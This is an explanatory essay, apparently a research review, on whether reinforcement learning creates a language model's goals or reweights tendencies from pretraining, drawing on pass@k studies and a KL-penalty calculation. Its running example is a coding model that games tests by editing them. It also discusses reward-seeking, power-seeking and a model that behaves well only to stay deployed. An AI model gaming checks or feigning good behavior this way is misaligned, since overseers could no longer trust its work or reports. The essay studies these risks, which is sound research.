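# Whether reinforcement learning creates a language model's goals or selects them from pretraining

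## What it means to say that reinforcement learning only reweights a model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Chatbots and coding assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that companies have trained further. One of the later training methods is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the kinds of attempt that score well more likely. Some researchers think this can build new things into a model, including goals. Others hold the reweighting view, which is that reinforcement learning only changes how often existing behaviors occur.

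Suppose we give a coding model a broken program and a set of tests, and ask it to repair the program. It usually does, but occasionally it edits the tests instead so that the broken program passes. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. If the model does this more often as training goes on, did training create the tendency or strengthen one the model already had?

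### From predicting text to earning a score

Training starts with pretraining on an enormous body of text. An optimization algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes, so that the word that actually comes next gets a higher probability. The result is called a base model.

Predicting text well takes more than grammar, because what people write depends on what they want. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a story produced by the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. A network can only continue a story like this sensibly if it keeps some track of what each character knows and wants. Marks and colleagues use the term "personas" for the characters that a model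 has learned to simulate. An earlier paper, *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), claimed more cautiously that language models *sometimes* infer approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text. The training text also includes a great deal of code, some of it presumably written by programmers who deleted failing tests.

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next. The training works as before, but on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as worked solutions to problems or dialogues in which an assistant answers well. The answers come from outside the model, so this stage can add new behaviors. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that training on a stronger model's solutions can extend the range of problems a model can solve. Some developers skip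 this stage and apply reinforcement learning straight to the base model. Either way, the model as it stands when reinforcement learning begins is the pre-RL checkpoint, and the probabilities it gives to different behaviors are its prior.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own attempts rather than from answers supplied to it. Most of the recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer or runs the tests. In a typical round, the model makes, say, eight attempts to fix the same broken program, and the checker gives each attempt a 1 or a 0. The algorithm compares each score with the average of the eight, then shifts the parameters to make above-average attempts more probable and below-average ones less probable. Suppose seven honest repairs fail and the eighth attempt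 edits the tests and scores 1. The update then makes test-editing more likely, because it received the same score a real repair would have.

If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average, so every difference is zero and the parameters don't change. As Yue and colleagues point out, methods of this family learn only from samples that the current model generates, so a behavior that never appears in a sample cannot be reinforced, however well it would have scored. Rare behaviors are also hard to reinforce. *Knapsack RL* (2025) calculates that at a success rate of 1 in 100, it takes about 100 attempts on average to get any learning signal from a problem, and 229 attempts for a 90% chance of one. With eight attempts the chance is about 8%. The same logic applies to misbehavior. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training selects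 among possible motives, many current models probably finish training without certain reward hacks that would have earned reward, because they never tried them.

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) shows a limit to this rule. The researchers asked a small model to find the path from the center of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint, where the graph had ten branches of ten nodes each. The model never succeeded, and four reinforcement learning methods, three of them designed to help with sparse rewards, failed to raise its success rate above zero. The researchers then mixed in an equal share of easier puzzles, with five branches of five nodes, without changing the algorithm, and the model learned to solve the hard puzzles too. The choice of easier puzzle mattered. When the added puzzles had only two branches, the model often searched two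 branches and gave up, which is not enough on a graph with ten.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) uses a different method to get past zero reward, giving partial credit for each test a program passes. In both cases, every update only reweighted attempts the model had made. Yet by the end of the run in the puzzle experiment, the model was doing something it had shown no sign of doing at the start. Saying that reinforcement learning "only reweights" can therefore be misleading about a whole run even when it is true of each update.

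### What agent theory predicts

Agent theory is the body of argument about how an idealized agent would behave if it were capable and maximized reward. Three of its predictions matter here.

One possibility is that the trained agent comes to care about reward itself. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyzes a formal agent that has to work out its goal from what it observes. Whenever the coding agent's program works, a 1 also appears in the record, so the agent could conclude that its goal is the working program or that its goal is the 1. No observation can refute the second reading, and an agent that adopts it has reason to take control of the record. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a plainer reason to expect reward-seeking: reward is a simple goal, and pursuing it directly takes no extra reasoning about why a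 high score would be useful.

Another prediction is that agents with very different final goals will converge on subgoals such as getting money, getting computing power and staying switched on, because these help with almost anything. This is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) set out to formalize mathematically. It defines a state's power as the state's average value across a wide range of reward functions, according to the summary by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). The 2019 paper proves that in many environments, the optimal policies for randomly chosen rewards tend to move toward high-power states.

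*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects to the inference, often drawn from the theorem, that an agent will pursue a subgoal because doing so would raise its chance of achieving a goal. Agents have several goals at once and do not always sacrifice the rest for one. A coding model might finish more repairs if it took over a second server, but if it also has a settled tendency to stay inside its assigned folder, the server's usefulness is not enough to predict what the model will do. The objection leaves the theorem intact, but it makes the prediction depend on the agent's other goals and tendencies, including, for a language model, any that remain from pretraining.

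The last prediction is that the outcome depends more on the reward than on the starting point. Textbook reinforcement learning has theorems showing that, under suitable conditions, which include trying all the options often enough, the learner converges to an optimal policy wherever it began. The best practical example is board games, where networks that started from random parameters reached superhuman play at chess and Go without learning from human games. Marks and colleagues concede that any agency such a network has cannot have come from pretraining, since there was none. Ngo and colleagues apply a milder version to language models, expecting that, all else equal, a model will learn the goals that correlate most consistently with reward. The "all else equal" matters a great deal, because a language model has already absorbed many people's goals before reinforcement learning begins, and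 it will never try most of the options open to it.

### The inference from reweighting to inherited goals

Put the reweighting view together with what pretraining does, and an argument against this picture suggests itself:

1. Reinforcement learning only raises the probability of behaviors already present in the base model.
2. Goal-directed behavior is already present in the base model.
3. So the goals of the trained model are inherited from pretraining.

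The support for premise 1 comes mostly from studies that sample base models hundreds or thousands of times and find correct answers that had seemed to require reinforcement learning. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) notes that a language model ordinarily gives every finite string of text a probability above zero. If any nonzero probability counts as "present", then everything is present in every base model and premise 1 is trivially true. To avoid this, the paper sets a probability threshold. If an attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $s$, then $n$ independent attempts include at least one success with probability $1-(1-s)^n$, so a success will rarely appear when $s$ is much smaller than $1/n$. A base model that edits the tests once in a hundred tries has the behavior in a sense that matters for training, but one that does so once in a trillion tries does not.

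Even with a threshold, the evidence for premise 1 is about a model's ability to solve a problem at all, whereas the conclusion is about its tendency to act or reason in a certain way across situations. Nearly every competent coding model can edit a test file, but that ability doesn't explain why a model does it unasked.

There is also evidence that later training does more than sharpen predictions. Marks and colleagues, who are sympathetic to inheritance, discuss a strict version of the view, on which further training works like conditioning a probability distribution. On this version, the model updates its guess about what sort of author it is imitating but otherwise remains a pure predictor of text. They then report a result that is hard to reconcile with it. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message, written in the user's voice, in which a coin flip would decide between a task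 the model prefers (a dice problem) and one it strongly disprefers (planning to poison a city's water). The model continued with the side that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and with the other side 1% of the time. A pure predictor should favor neither side, and over many variants the base model chose the two about equally often. The experiment doesn't show which stage of later training produced the bias, and Marks and colleagues suggest that the assistant's character may be influencing text written in the user's voice.

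Premise 2 looks safer but has a different weakness. A base model can write a David who undercuts a friend or one who recommends her warmly, and it can continue the work of a careful programmer or a lazy one. If goals of every description are present, we learn very little about which goal the trained model will have from knowing that it was among them. We would also need to know what selected it.

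### Three questions in one

"Where do a model's goals come from?" runs together questions that can have different answers. For the coding model they are these.

The test-editing may have first come from pretraining text about programmers who did the same, or from a fine-tuning example that changed a test file for good reasons. The model could also have first produced it during reinforcement learning, by chance, when it combined ordinary steps (opening a file, changing a line, running tests).

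The tendency presumably became common because the checker gave it full marks. How fast a tendency grows depends on both the reward (how much more it earns than the average attempt) and the prior (how often it occurs to begin with).

*What is it directed at?* This question is the hardest to answer from the outside. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers a coding agent much like this one and finds that training would favor several kinds of motive about equally. Three of them would lead the agent to edit the same file during training. The agent might want reward. It might have a long-term aim of its own and collect reward because models that score well get deployed. Or it might have no overall aim, only a bundle of narrow habits, including making failing tests pass by whatever means.

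Models with different motives behave differently when conditions change. Suppose the developer tells the model that the visible tests no longer count and that a person will read the program instead. A model that conditions its behavior on what the grader rewards should stop editing tests, while one with a test-passing habit may well continue. A model with a long-term aim should behave well for as long as good behavior keeps it in use. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, argues that motives matter because near-identical behavior in training can lead to radically different results in deployment.

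So the answer to the first question might be "inherited" and the answer to the second "because of the reward", with the third still open. Showing that test-editing occurs in the base model answers only the first.

### Three things a goal can be

The word "goal" causes its own trouble, since researchers use it for at least three things.

A goal can be a pattern in behavior, meaning that an observer can predict what a model does by treating it as if it aimed at some outcome. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on finding its way to a target square in a grid. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the target every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up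 in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. Judged by behavior alone, it perhaps had a faint goal of collecting keys. Behavior is also limited as evidence because a model may aim at the target but be unable to reach it.

A goal can also be an internal representation that guides behavior. Ngo and colleagues say a model has such a goal when it regularly chooses what to do by forecasting which actions would bring about the outcomes it favors. Researchers have to look for it in the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Arghal and colleagues could decode a rough map of the grid from the activations, including the positions of the model and the target, and the model's moves broadly fitted the map. In the coding model, the equivalent would be a representation of "all tests pass" that the network compares possible edits against.

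In the third sense, a goal is a trait of a simulated character. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, proposed describing chatbots this way so that people could use ordinary psychological words without attributing human qualities to the network itself. Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a half-sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed it by giving the goal as making paperclips. Making paperclips is the stock example of a runaway AI's goal, and they find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training encouraged it. On this reading, the coding model that edits tests is playing a programmer who cuts corners.

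These senses can diverge. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested models playing characters whose beliefs differ from the modern consensus, such as an Aristotle who denies that the Earth orbits the Sun, and measured whether the model's internal representation of what is true also changed. Prompting and ordinary supervised fine-tuning changed what the model said but barely changed the representation. Emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow training on one narrow kind of bad behavior, came with a large change in the representation. The paper measured beliefs, so applying its findings to goals is an analogy, though a fairly close one.

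Experiments on where goals come from differ in which of the three they measure. Studies that sample a base model for correct answers measure only ability, which is none of the three. Most work on misbehavior after training measures behavior, and a smaller part looks inside the network for the representations behind a character. Reinforcement learning might, for example, make a model edit tests ten times as often by drawing more heavily on a representation of a dishonest character formed in pretraining. The goal would then be new as a pattern in behavior but old as a representation.

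## Sampling the base model many times

If a trained model solves a problem that its base model got wrong, training may have added an ability, or it may have made a rare success common. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities from one attempt by each model, so they let the base model try the problem hundreds of times and check whether any attempt is correct.

### How pass@k works

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 counts a problem as solved even if 255 of the 256 attempts fail.

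Drawing exactly k attempts per problem gives a noisy estimate. Researchers usually draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and work out how often a random choice of k attempts from the n would contain a success:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that all k attempts drawn are failures. The final score is the average over all problems. If a model solves a problem in 2 of 128 attempts, the formula gives a pass@8 of about 12%, a pass@64 of about 75% and a pass@128 of 100%.

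Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@k at large k. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 5%, and training raises A to 90% but lowers B to 0%. Average accuracy rises from 17.5% to 45%. But given 100 attempts at each problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only A, so their pass@k curves cross.

### Where the curves cross

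In April 2025 Yue and colleagues looked for this crossing, mostly in models that other groups had already trained. For mathematics, they compared four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B) with versions trained with RLVR on two standard problem sets, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). They tested each pair on six benchmarks, the hardest of which was AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school competition. They also tested models on programming and on problems with images. For those tasks they started from models that already had supervised fine-tuning, because reinforcement learning straight from a base model tends to be unstable there.

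Both models in a pair got the same prompt, the same temperature of 0.6, which keeps sampling fairly close to the most probable words, and the same limit of 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. The number of attempts per problem ranged from 128 to 1,024. Base models usually get a few worked examples in the prompt to show them what an answer looks like. Yue and colleagues left these out, which if anything put the base models at a disadvantage.

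At k = 1, the trained models scored higher than the base models. As k grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Models from two stronger training recipes did better at small k, with a lead of nearly 30 points on AIME 2024, but the base models still overtook them as k grew. The programming and image results followed the same pattern.

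The lists of individual problems are more informative than the averages. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a stretch of about fifty programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model missed. Training raised accuracy toward 100% on many problems and lowered it to zero on some others, much like problems A and B above.

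### Were the base model's successes luck?

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right, and 1,024 guesses have about a 64% chance of including the answer. A base model's single success in a thousand attempts could therefore be luck. Lucky guesses are much less of a problem in programming, because a wrong program will hardly ever pass a whole suite of tests by accident, and the curves cross there too.

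For mathematics, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning themselves. On GSM8K, they checked the problems that each model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. Each model had 25 such problems, and they found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of the base model's and 23 of the trained model's. For AIME, they first removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, which left 18. Among the hardest of these that each model solved, they found a sound chain for 5 of the base model's 6, leaving aside one unclear case, and for 4 of the trained model's 6.

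These checks were fairly forgiving. Yue and colleagues print two AIME solutions as examples of correct reasoning, one of which is to a problem about how many of a town's 900 residents own all four listed items. The base model sets up the right equation, but adds the ownership figures to 1,924 instead of 2,024 and calculates the amount to subtract as 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so it gets the right answer, 73. I would not call this a guess, since the method is correct, but it shows that a base model's rare success can come from a sound plan that the model can't carry out reliably.

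They also asked whether the trained model's reasoning would surprise the base model. The measure here is perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_T\right)^{-1/T}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in a response, and each $p$ is the probability the model assigns to one of those tokens, given the problem and all the earlier tokens. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. On two AIME problems, Yue and colleagues took 16 responses from each model and computed the base model's perplexity on all of them. The trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the perplexity range of the base model's responses, so they looked like what the base model tends to write. From this and the coverage results, they concluded that all the reasoning paths of the trained model already exist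 in the base model. That is a strong claim to rest on two problems, and perplexity has another weakness in long tasks.

### Other algorithms, longer training and distillation

The choice of training algorithm made little difference in an experiment by Yue and colleagues. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with six different algorithms on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 new ones. Single-attempt accuracy on the new problems rose from 10.2% to between 23.8% and 28.1%. Pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, started at 69.1% and ended between 67.0% and 69.7%. With all six algorithms, the trained model's single-attempt accuracy stayed more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256.

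Training for longer made coverage worse. These are their percentages for GRPO, the common algorithm that scores each attempt against the average of its group:

| Training steps | Practice problems, pass@1 | Practice problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
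| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After step 150, accuracy rose another 16 points on the practice problems but only 3 on new ones. Much of the later training therefore probably taught the model the practice problems themselves. Meanwhile, pass@256 fell on both sets.

The fall is only partly explained by the trained model's attempts being too alike. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, its coverage improved slightly but remained below the base model's. Sampling 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 also helped a little. Adding a penalty for drifting away from the starting model made pass@128 much lower.

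Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's output, gave a different result. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The distilled version scored clearly higher at every k. This is a useful control because it shows that pass@k can detect a wider range of abilities when there is one. The comparison doesn't show where DeepSeek-R1's own abilities came from, and that model is itself a product of reinforcement learning.

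### Twenty-nine repaired failures

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) took a more direct approach in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* They found 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen math model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterward, then sampled the original model 64 times on each. It solved all 29 at least once.

This was an easy test, however. The untrained model was counted as failing a problem if it got the answer wrong when always picking the most probable next token. With ordinary sampling, its pass@1 on these problems was already 23.5%, and its pass@8 was 78%. The result is therefore good evidence about everyday improvements on grade-school problems, but little evidence about whether training can help a model solve problems that the base model almost never solves.

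Du and colleagues also looked inside a second small Qwen model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognizable kind of text. They fitted one set of features to the starting model and all its training checkpoints, so that each feature kept its meaning throughout. Only about ten features changed substantially. Those that grew stronger mostly concerned layout, such as breaks between steps and the marks around a formula, and most of that growth happened in the first 50 training steps.

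They then added the strengthened features to the starting model's activations without training it. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the 17.5% reached with reinforcement learning. When the grader ignored format, accuracy changed much less. Much of the early improvement in mathematics scores therefore came from the model learning to put its answer in the required format.

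Removing features connected with arithmetic badly hurt the model's performance in mathematics, but adding them to the starting model recovered only a small part of the gain from training. Adding features is apparently enough to produce the layout, but reasoning depends on a computation that the model has to sustain from one step to the next.

### Getting the gains without training

A correct answer among 256 attempts is useful only to someone who can recognize it, and pass@k relies on a checker to do that. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, did without the checker by sampling from base models in a way that favors responses to which the model assigns high probability. They replaced the probability $p(x)$ of a complete response with something proportional to $p(x)^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is greater than 1. If $\alpha$ is 4, a response that was twice as probable as another becomes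 16 times as probable.

These new probabilities can't be computed directly, because that would require a sum over every possible response. The method starts with a draft, picks a random point in it, and rewrites everything from there on. It then keeps either the old version or the new one, with odds that depend on each version's probability under the base model, and repeats the process. Lowering the temperature sharpens each choice of token separately, while this method sharpens the distribution over whole responses. It can therefore favor a token that is less likely at that step but leads to one very probable continuation.

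This method nearly matched reinforcement learning on MATH500, a set of competition problems. It did better than reinforcement learning on HumanEval, a programming benchmark outside the area the comparison model had trained on. It also kept the variety that reinforcement learning tends to destroy, but it used much more computation per answer. These results are better evidence for the reweighting view than a high pass@k, because the base model's own probabilities were enough to pick out the good responses.

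### Results that point the other way

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, argue that the loss of coverage comes from the order of the training stages. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens of math-heavy text and saved checkpoints along the way. They then applied reinforcement learning to the checkpoints, either directly or after supervised fine-tuning.

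Reinforcement learning without prior supervised fine-tuning worked surprisingly early in pretraining. At a checkpoint that had seen only 4 billion tokens, it raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18% and also raised pass@32 substantially. Some runs from the earliest checkpoints did not improve. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, so reinforcement learning could do little more than refine them.

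This can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also trained their mathematics models directly from base models, and their curves still crossed. The curves often crossed only after tens or hundreds of attempts, and Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32, so their base checkpoints might have caught up with more attempts. Their results also suggest that pretraining plays a large role. Reinforcement learning improved the model less on the harder MATH problems, and adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to pretraining increased the gains more than making the model four times larger did.

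Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, went up to 256 attempts. Their starting point was that a model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, so the problems just beyond its reach are the ones it can't learn from. Their method repeats three stages:

1. Sample the model up to 256 times on each training problem, and sort the problems by how many attempts the first success takes.
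2. Pick ten problems that the model barely solves and ten that it just fails to solve, have a teacher model write out solutions, and fine-tune on these.
3. Run ordinary reinforcement learning on a range of problems chosen to be hard but not hopeless.

After three rounds, average pass@256 across five models was 9.8 points higher than at the start. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, the starting models failed to solve 538 test problems in 256 attempts. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these, but 350 problems were still unsolved in total, so they must have failed on about 38 that the starting models had solved.

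The gain is real, but reward alone didn't produce it. The teacher's solutions added material from outside the model, as distillation does, and Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation widens coverage. The curriculum runs had a teacher and used a different selection of problems from the ordinary runs, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each difference contributed.

The average for ordinary reinforcement learning also hides large differences between models. Ordinary reinforcement learning cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's pass@256 on MATH500 from 73.6% to 55.4%, but raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum achieved. The Qwen3-8B gain is about seven problems on a 30-problem test, but it is evidence against any general rule that ordinary reinforcement learning never widens coverage.

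Longer training may also matter. Liu, Diao and colleagues reported in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model solves, and Du and colleagues cite this as evidence against the view that training only sharpens existing abilities. Du and colleagues' own long run gives modest support. When they restarted training from an apparent plateau and continued for 2,000 steps, accuracy with format ignored rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. They count this as a real gain in reasoning, and better formatting can't explain it. However, the figures measure one-attempt accuracy, so they don't show that the newly solved problems had been out of reach. Training length also can't be the only factor, because coverage fell steadily over the 450 steps in the table above.

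### Chess and ciphers

Another way to test the role of pretraining is to choose a subject that the training text covers poorly, such as chess. Networks with no pretraining have mastered chess, but language models have not come close. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train language models on chess, and all of them leveled off far below expert play. Giving the models graded feedback on their moves often worked better than only marking moves right or wrong, but they still leveled off. Based on further experiments, the paper attributes this limit to the pretrained models' poor understanding of chess, which reinforcement learning alone may not be able to make up for.

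*Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) found a similar limit even after giving a small model a better starting point, by training it on written explanations of chess puzzles before applying reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning consistently improved results on beginner and intermediate puzzles, but on expert puzzles it helped less or made results worse. The paper suggests that the written explanations may not capture the real logic of the hardest puzzles, in which case rewarding the right final move would have little sound reasoning to reinforce.

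Reward can clearly build chess skill from nothing in one setting but struggles to do so in another. Yue and colleagues offer a plausible reason. A chess program chooses among a few dozen legal moves, so even random play sometimes wins, whereas a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens at every step, and random text earns no reward. The model needs pretraining to get any reward, but pretraining also keeps its attempts close to what it already tends to write.

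*All Code, No Thought* (Guo et al., 2026) found that models can reason accurately in well-known ciphers such as rot13, which shifts each letter 13 places, but struggle with rare ones. This ability correlates with how common a cipher is in pretraining data, which also suggests that pretraining is important. The paper tested prompting and fine-tuning, but not reinforcement learning itself.

### Fifty steps in a row

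Most of these problems are short, but agents that operate a computer may have to take dozens of steps in a row. On tasks that long, a rare behavior becomes harder to distinguish from an absent one.

Take a task with 50 steps, and suppose that the base model gets each one right with probability 0.5. Training raises this to 0.95. If the steps are independent and all of them have to be right, the chance of completing the task changes as follows:

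$$0.5^{50} \approx 9 \times 10^{-16} \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad 0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$$

The trained model succeeds about 8% of the time. We would need to sample the base model roughly 800 trillion times to have an even chance of seeing it succeed once, so by any practical test it can't do this task. Yet at each step, training only made the model do more often what it already did half the time.

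Reinforcement learning could not teach the model the full task directly, because no attempt would succeed, but it could start with shorter tasks. The model would complete a five-step task made of the same kind of steps about 3% of the time, and a group of eight attempts would include a success about 22% of the time, which is enough to learn from. Once the model gets each step right with probability 0.8, it completes ten-step tasks about 11% of the time, and training can continue with progressively longer tasks. Practice on easier versions of the star-shaped puzzles similarly got a model past a success rate of zero.

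The change wouldn't show up in perplexity at all. If the base model chooses between two equally likely options at each of the 50 steps, every possible sequence has a perplexity of exactly 2, including the one that works. A perplexity analysis can rule out responses full of tokens that are unlikely under the base model, but it can't identify a rare combination of ordinary tokens.

Real tasks are more forgiving than this, because there is usually more than one way to succeed and an agent can often recover from a mistake. But something similar does seem to happen. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied models that use a computer's command line. They separated skills, such as writing a valid command, from behaviors that extend over several steps, such as checking a result before finishing or giving up on an approach that keeps failing.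 The models' skills before reinforcement learning were strongly related to their skills afterward, but how they combined those skills changed considerably.

They also tested how well individual skills and longer patterns could each separate successful attempts from failed ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Individual skills scored about 0.55, and the longer patterns scored 0.74, up from 0.64 before reinforcement learning. This is a correlation, so the patterns may partly be a sign of success rather than its cause. Still, habits like checking one's work are closer to tendencies than anything pass@k measures, and reinforcement learning seems to have changed them here.

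### What pass@k cannot settle

A failure to find a solution in 256 attempts doesn't show that the model had nothing to build on, as the 50-step task shows. A success also shows little if the model gets enough attempts, since even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that their base models succeed within a realistic number of attempts, 128 or 1,024. That answers the objection for their problems, but the boundary still depends on how many samples a researcher can draw.

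The result also depends on the details of the test. In the experiments by Cai and colleagues, Qwen3-8B without further training solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt and 23.3% of them within 256 attempts. In *RL Starts before RL*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that a model of the same name, also without further training, reached 24.9% accuracy on the same benchmark with single attempts. Differences in prompts, length limits or answer formats could produce such a gap, and they can easily make an ability look absent.

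Even a careful pass@k curve doesn't predict how a model will turn out after reinforcement learning. Dong and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning to two versions of Qwen3-8B, the untouched model and one that had first gone through a form of distillation in which the student writes its own responses and a larger teacher model supplies its probabilities for each next token. Before reinforcement learning, their pass@k scores were nearly identical: 18.4% and 19.3% at k = 1, and 80.4% and 80.0% at k = 64. Afterward, the untouched model averaged 51.90 across eight benchmarks and the distilled one averaged 59.18.

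A third version, trained by ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions, had the best average of the three before reinforcement learning and the worst afterward. Its probability had become much more concentrated, with little left on alternative choices. Dong and colleagues suggest that the distilled model did well because it had moved closer to the teacher while keeping more probability on alternatives. Whether or not that is the reason, two models can solve the same share of problems and still give reinforcement learning quite different priors to work on.

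### Solvable problems and chosen actions

Everything so far concerns whether a model can succeed. We can see a model's goal in the way it chooses to succeed when there are several, and pass@k does not record that choice.

Suppose that the coding model from the earlier example attempts to fix the broken program 100 times. Before training, it repairs the program honestly 30 times and edits the tests twice. After training, it makes 5 honest repairs and edits the tests 90 times. If the checker accepts both, accuracy rises from 32% to 95%, and the training looks successful. Coverage over the 100 attempts is the same before and after, because the problem counts as solved if any attempt passes. This would be true even with a stricter checker that rejects edited tests, since a few honest repairs remain. Coverage therefore doesn't show that the model has switched from mostly making honest repairs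 to mostly editing the tests.

In mathematics, it rarely matters which of several valid derivations a model still uses after training, which is probably why these studies could treat all correct answers as equal. But they also found that training narrows a model's range, which suggests that some ways of succeeding displace others. In the coding example, it matters very much which ones remain.

To learn about tendencies from repeated sampling, researchers would have to sort the successful attempts by how they succeeded and count each kind before and after training. The count before training would give the prior for test-editing, which can't be worked out from the overall success rate. If a base model succeeds in 32 of 100 attempts, 30 of those successes could be honest repairs, or only 2.

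## Calculating which tendencies grow during reinforcement learning

If we know how often a model edits tests before reinforcement learning, we can try to calculate how often it will do so afterward. The result depends on the starting frequency (the prior), the tendency's selective advantage (how much more reward the model earns than average on attempts that show the tendency), and the length and strength of training. Under simple assumptions, a tendency that starts in one in a million attempts can end up in nearly every attempt, even though training only reweights tendencies the model already has.

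### Training with a penalty for drifting

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the model drifts away from its pre-RL checkpoint. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Training then tries to maximize

$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $y$ is a possible response, $\pi_0(y)$ is its prior probability, $\pi(y)$ is its probability under the trained model and $R(y)$ is its reward. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best possible $\pi$. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total, so $R(y) - \beta \ln(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ must be the same for every response.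 Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Training multiplies each response's prior probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists also derived it in the 2000s, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it on their own.

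Suppose the coding model faces a program that is too hard for it to repair, so that honest attempts earn 0. Once in a million attempts it edits the tests instead and earns 1. The optimum then depends on $\beta$ as follows:

| Penalty strength β | Factor for a reward of 1 | Final share of test-editing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 0.07 | 1.6 million | 62% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% |

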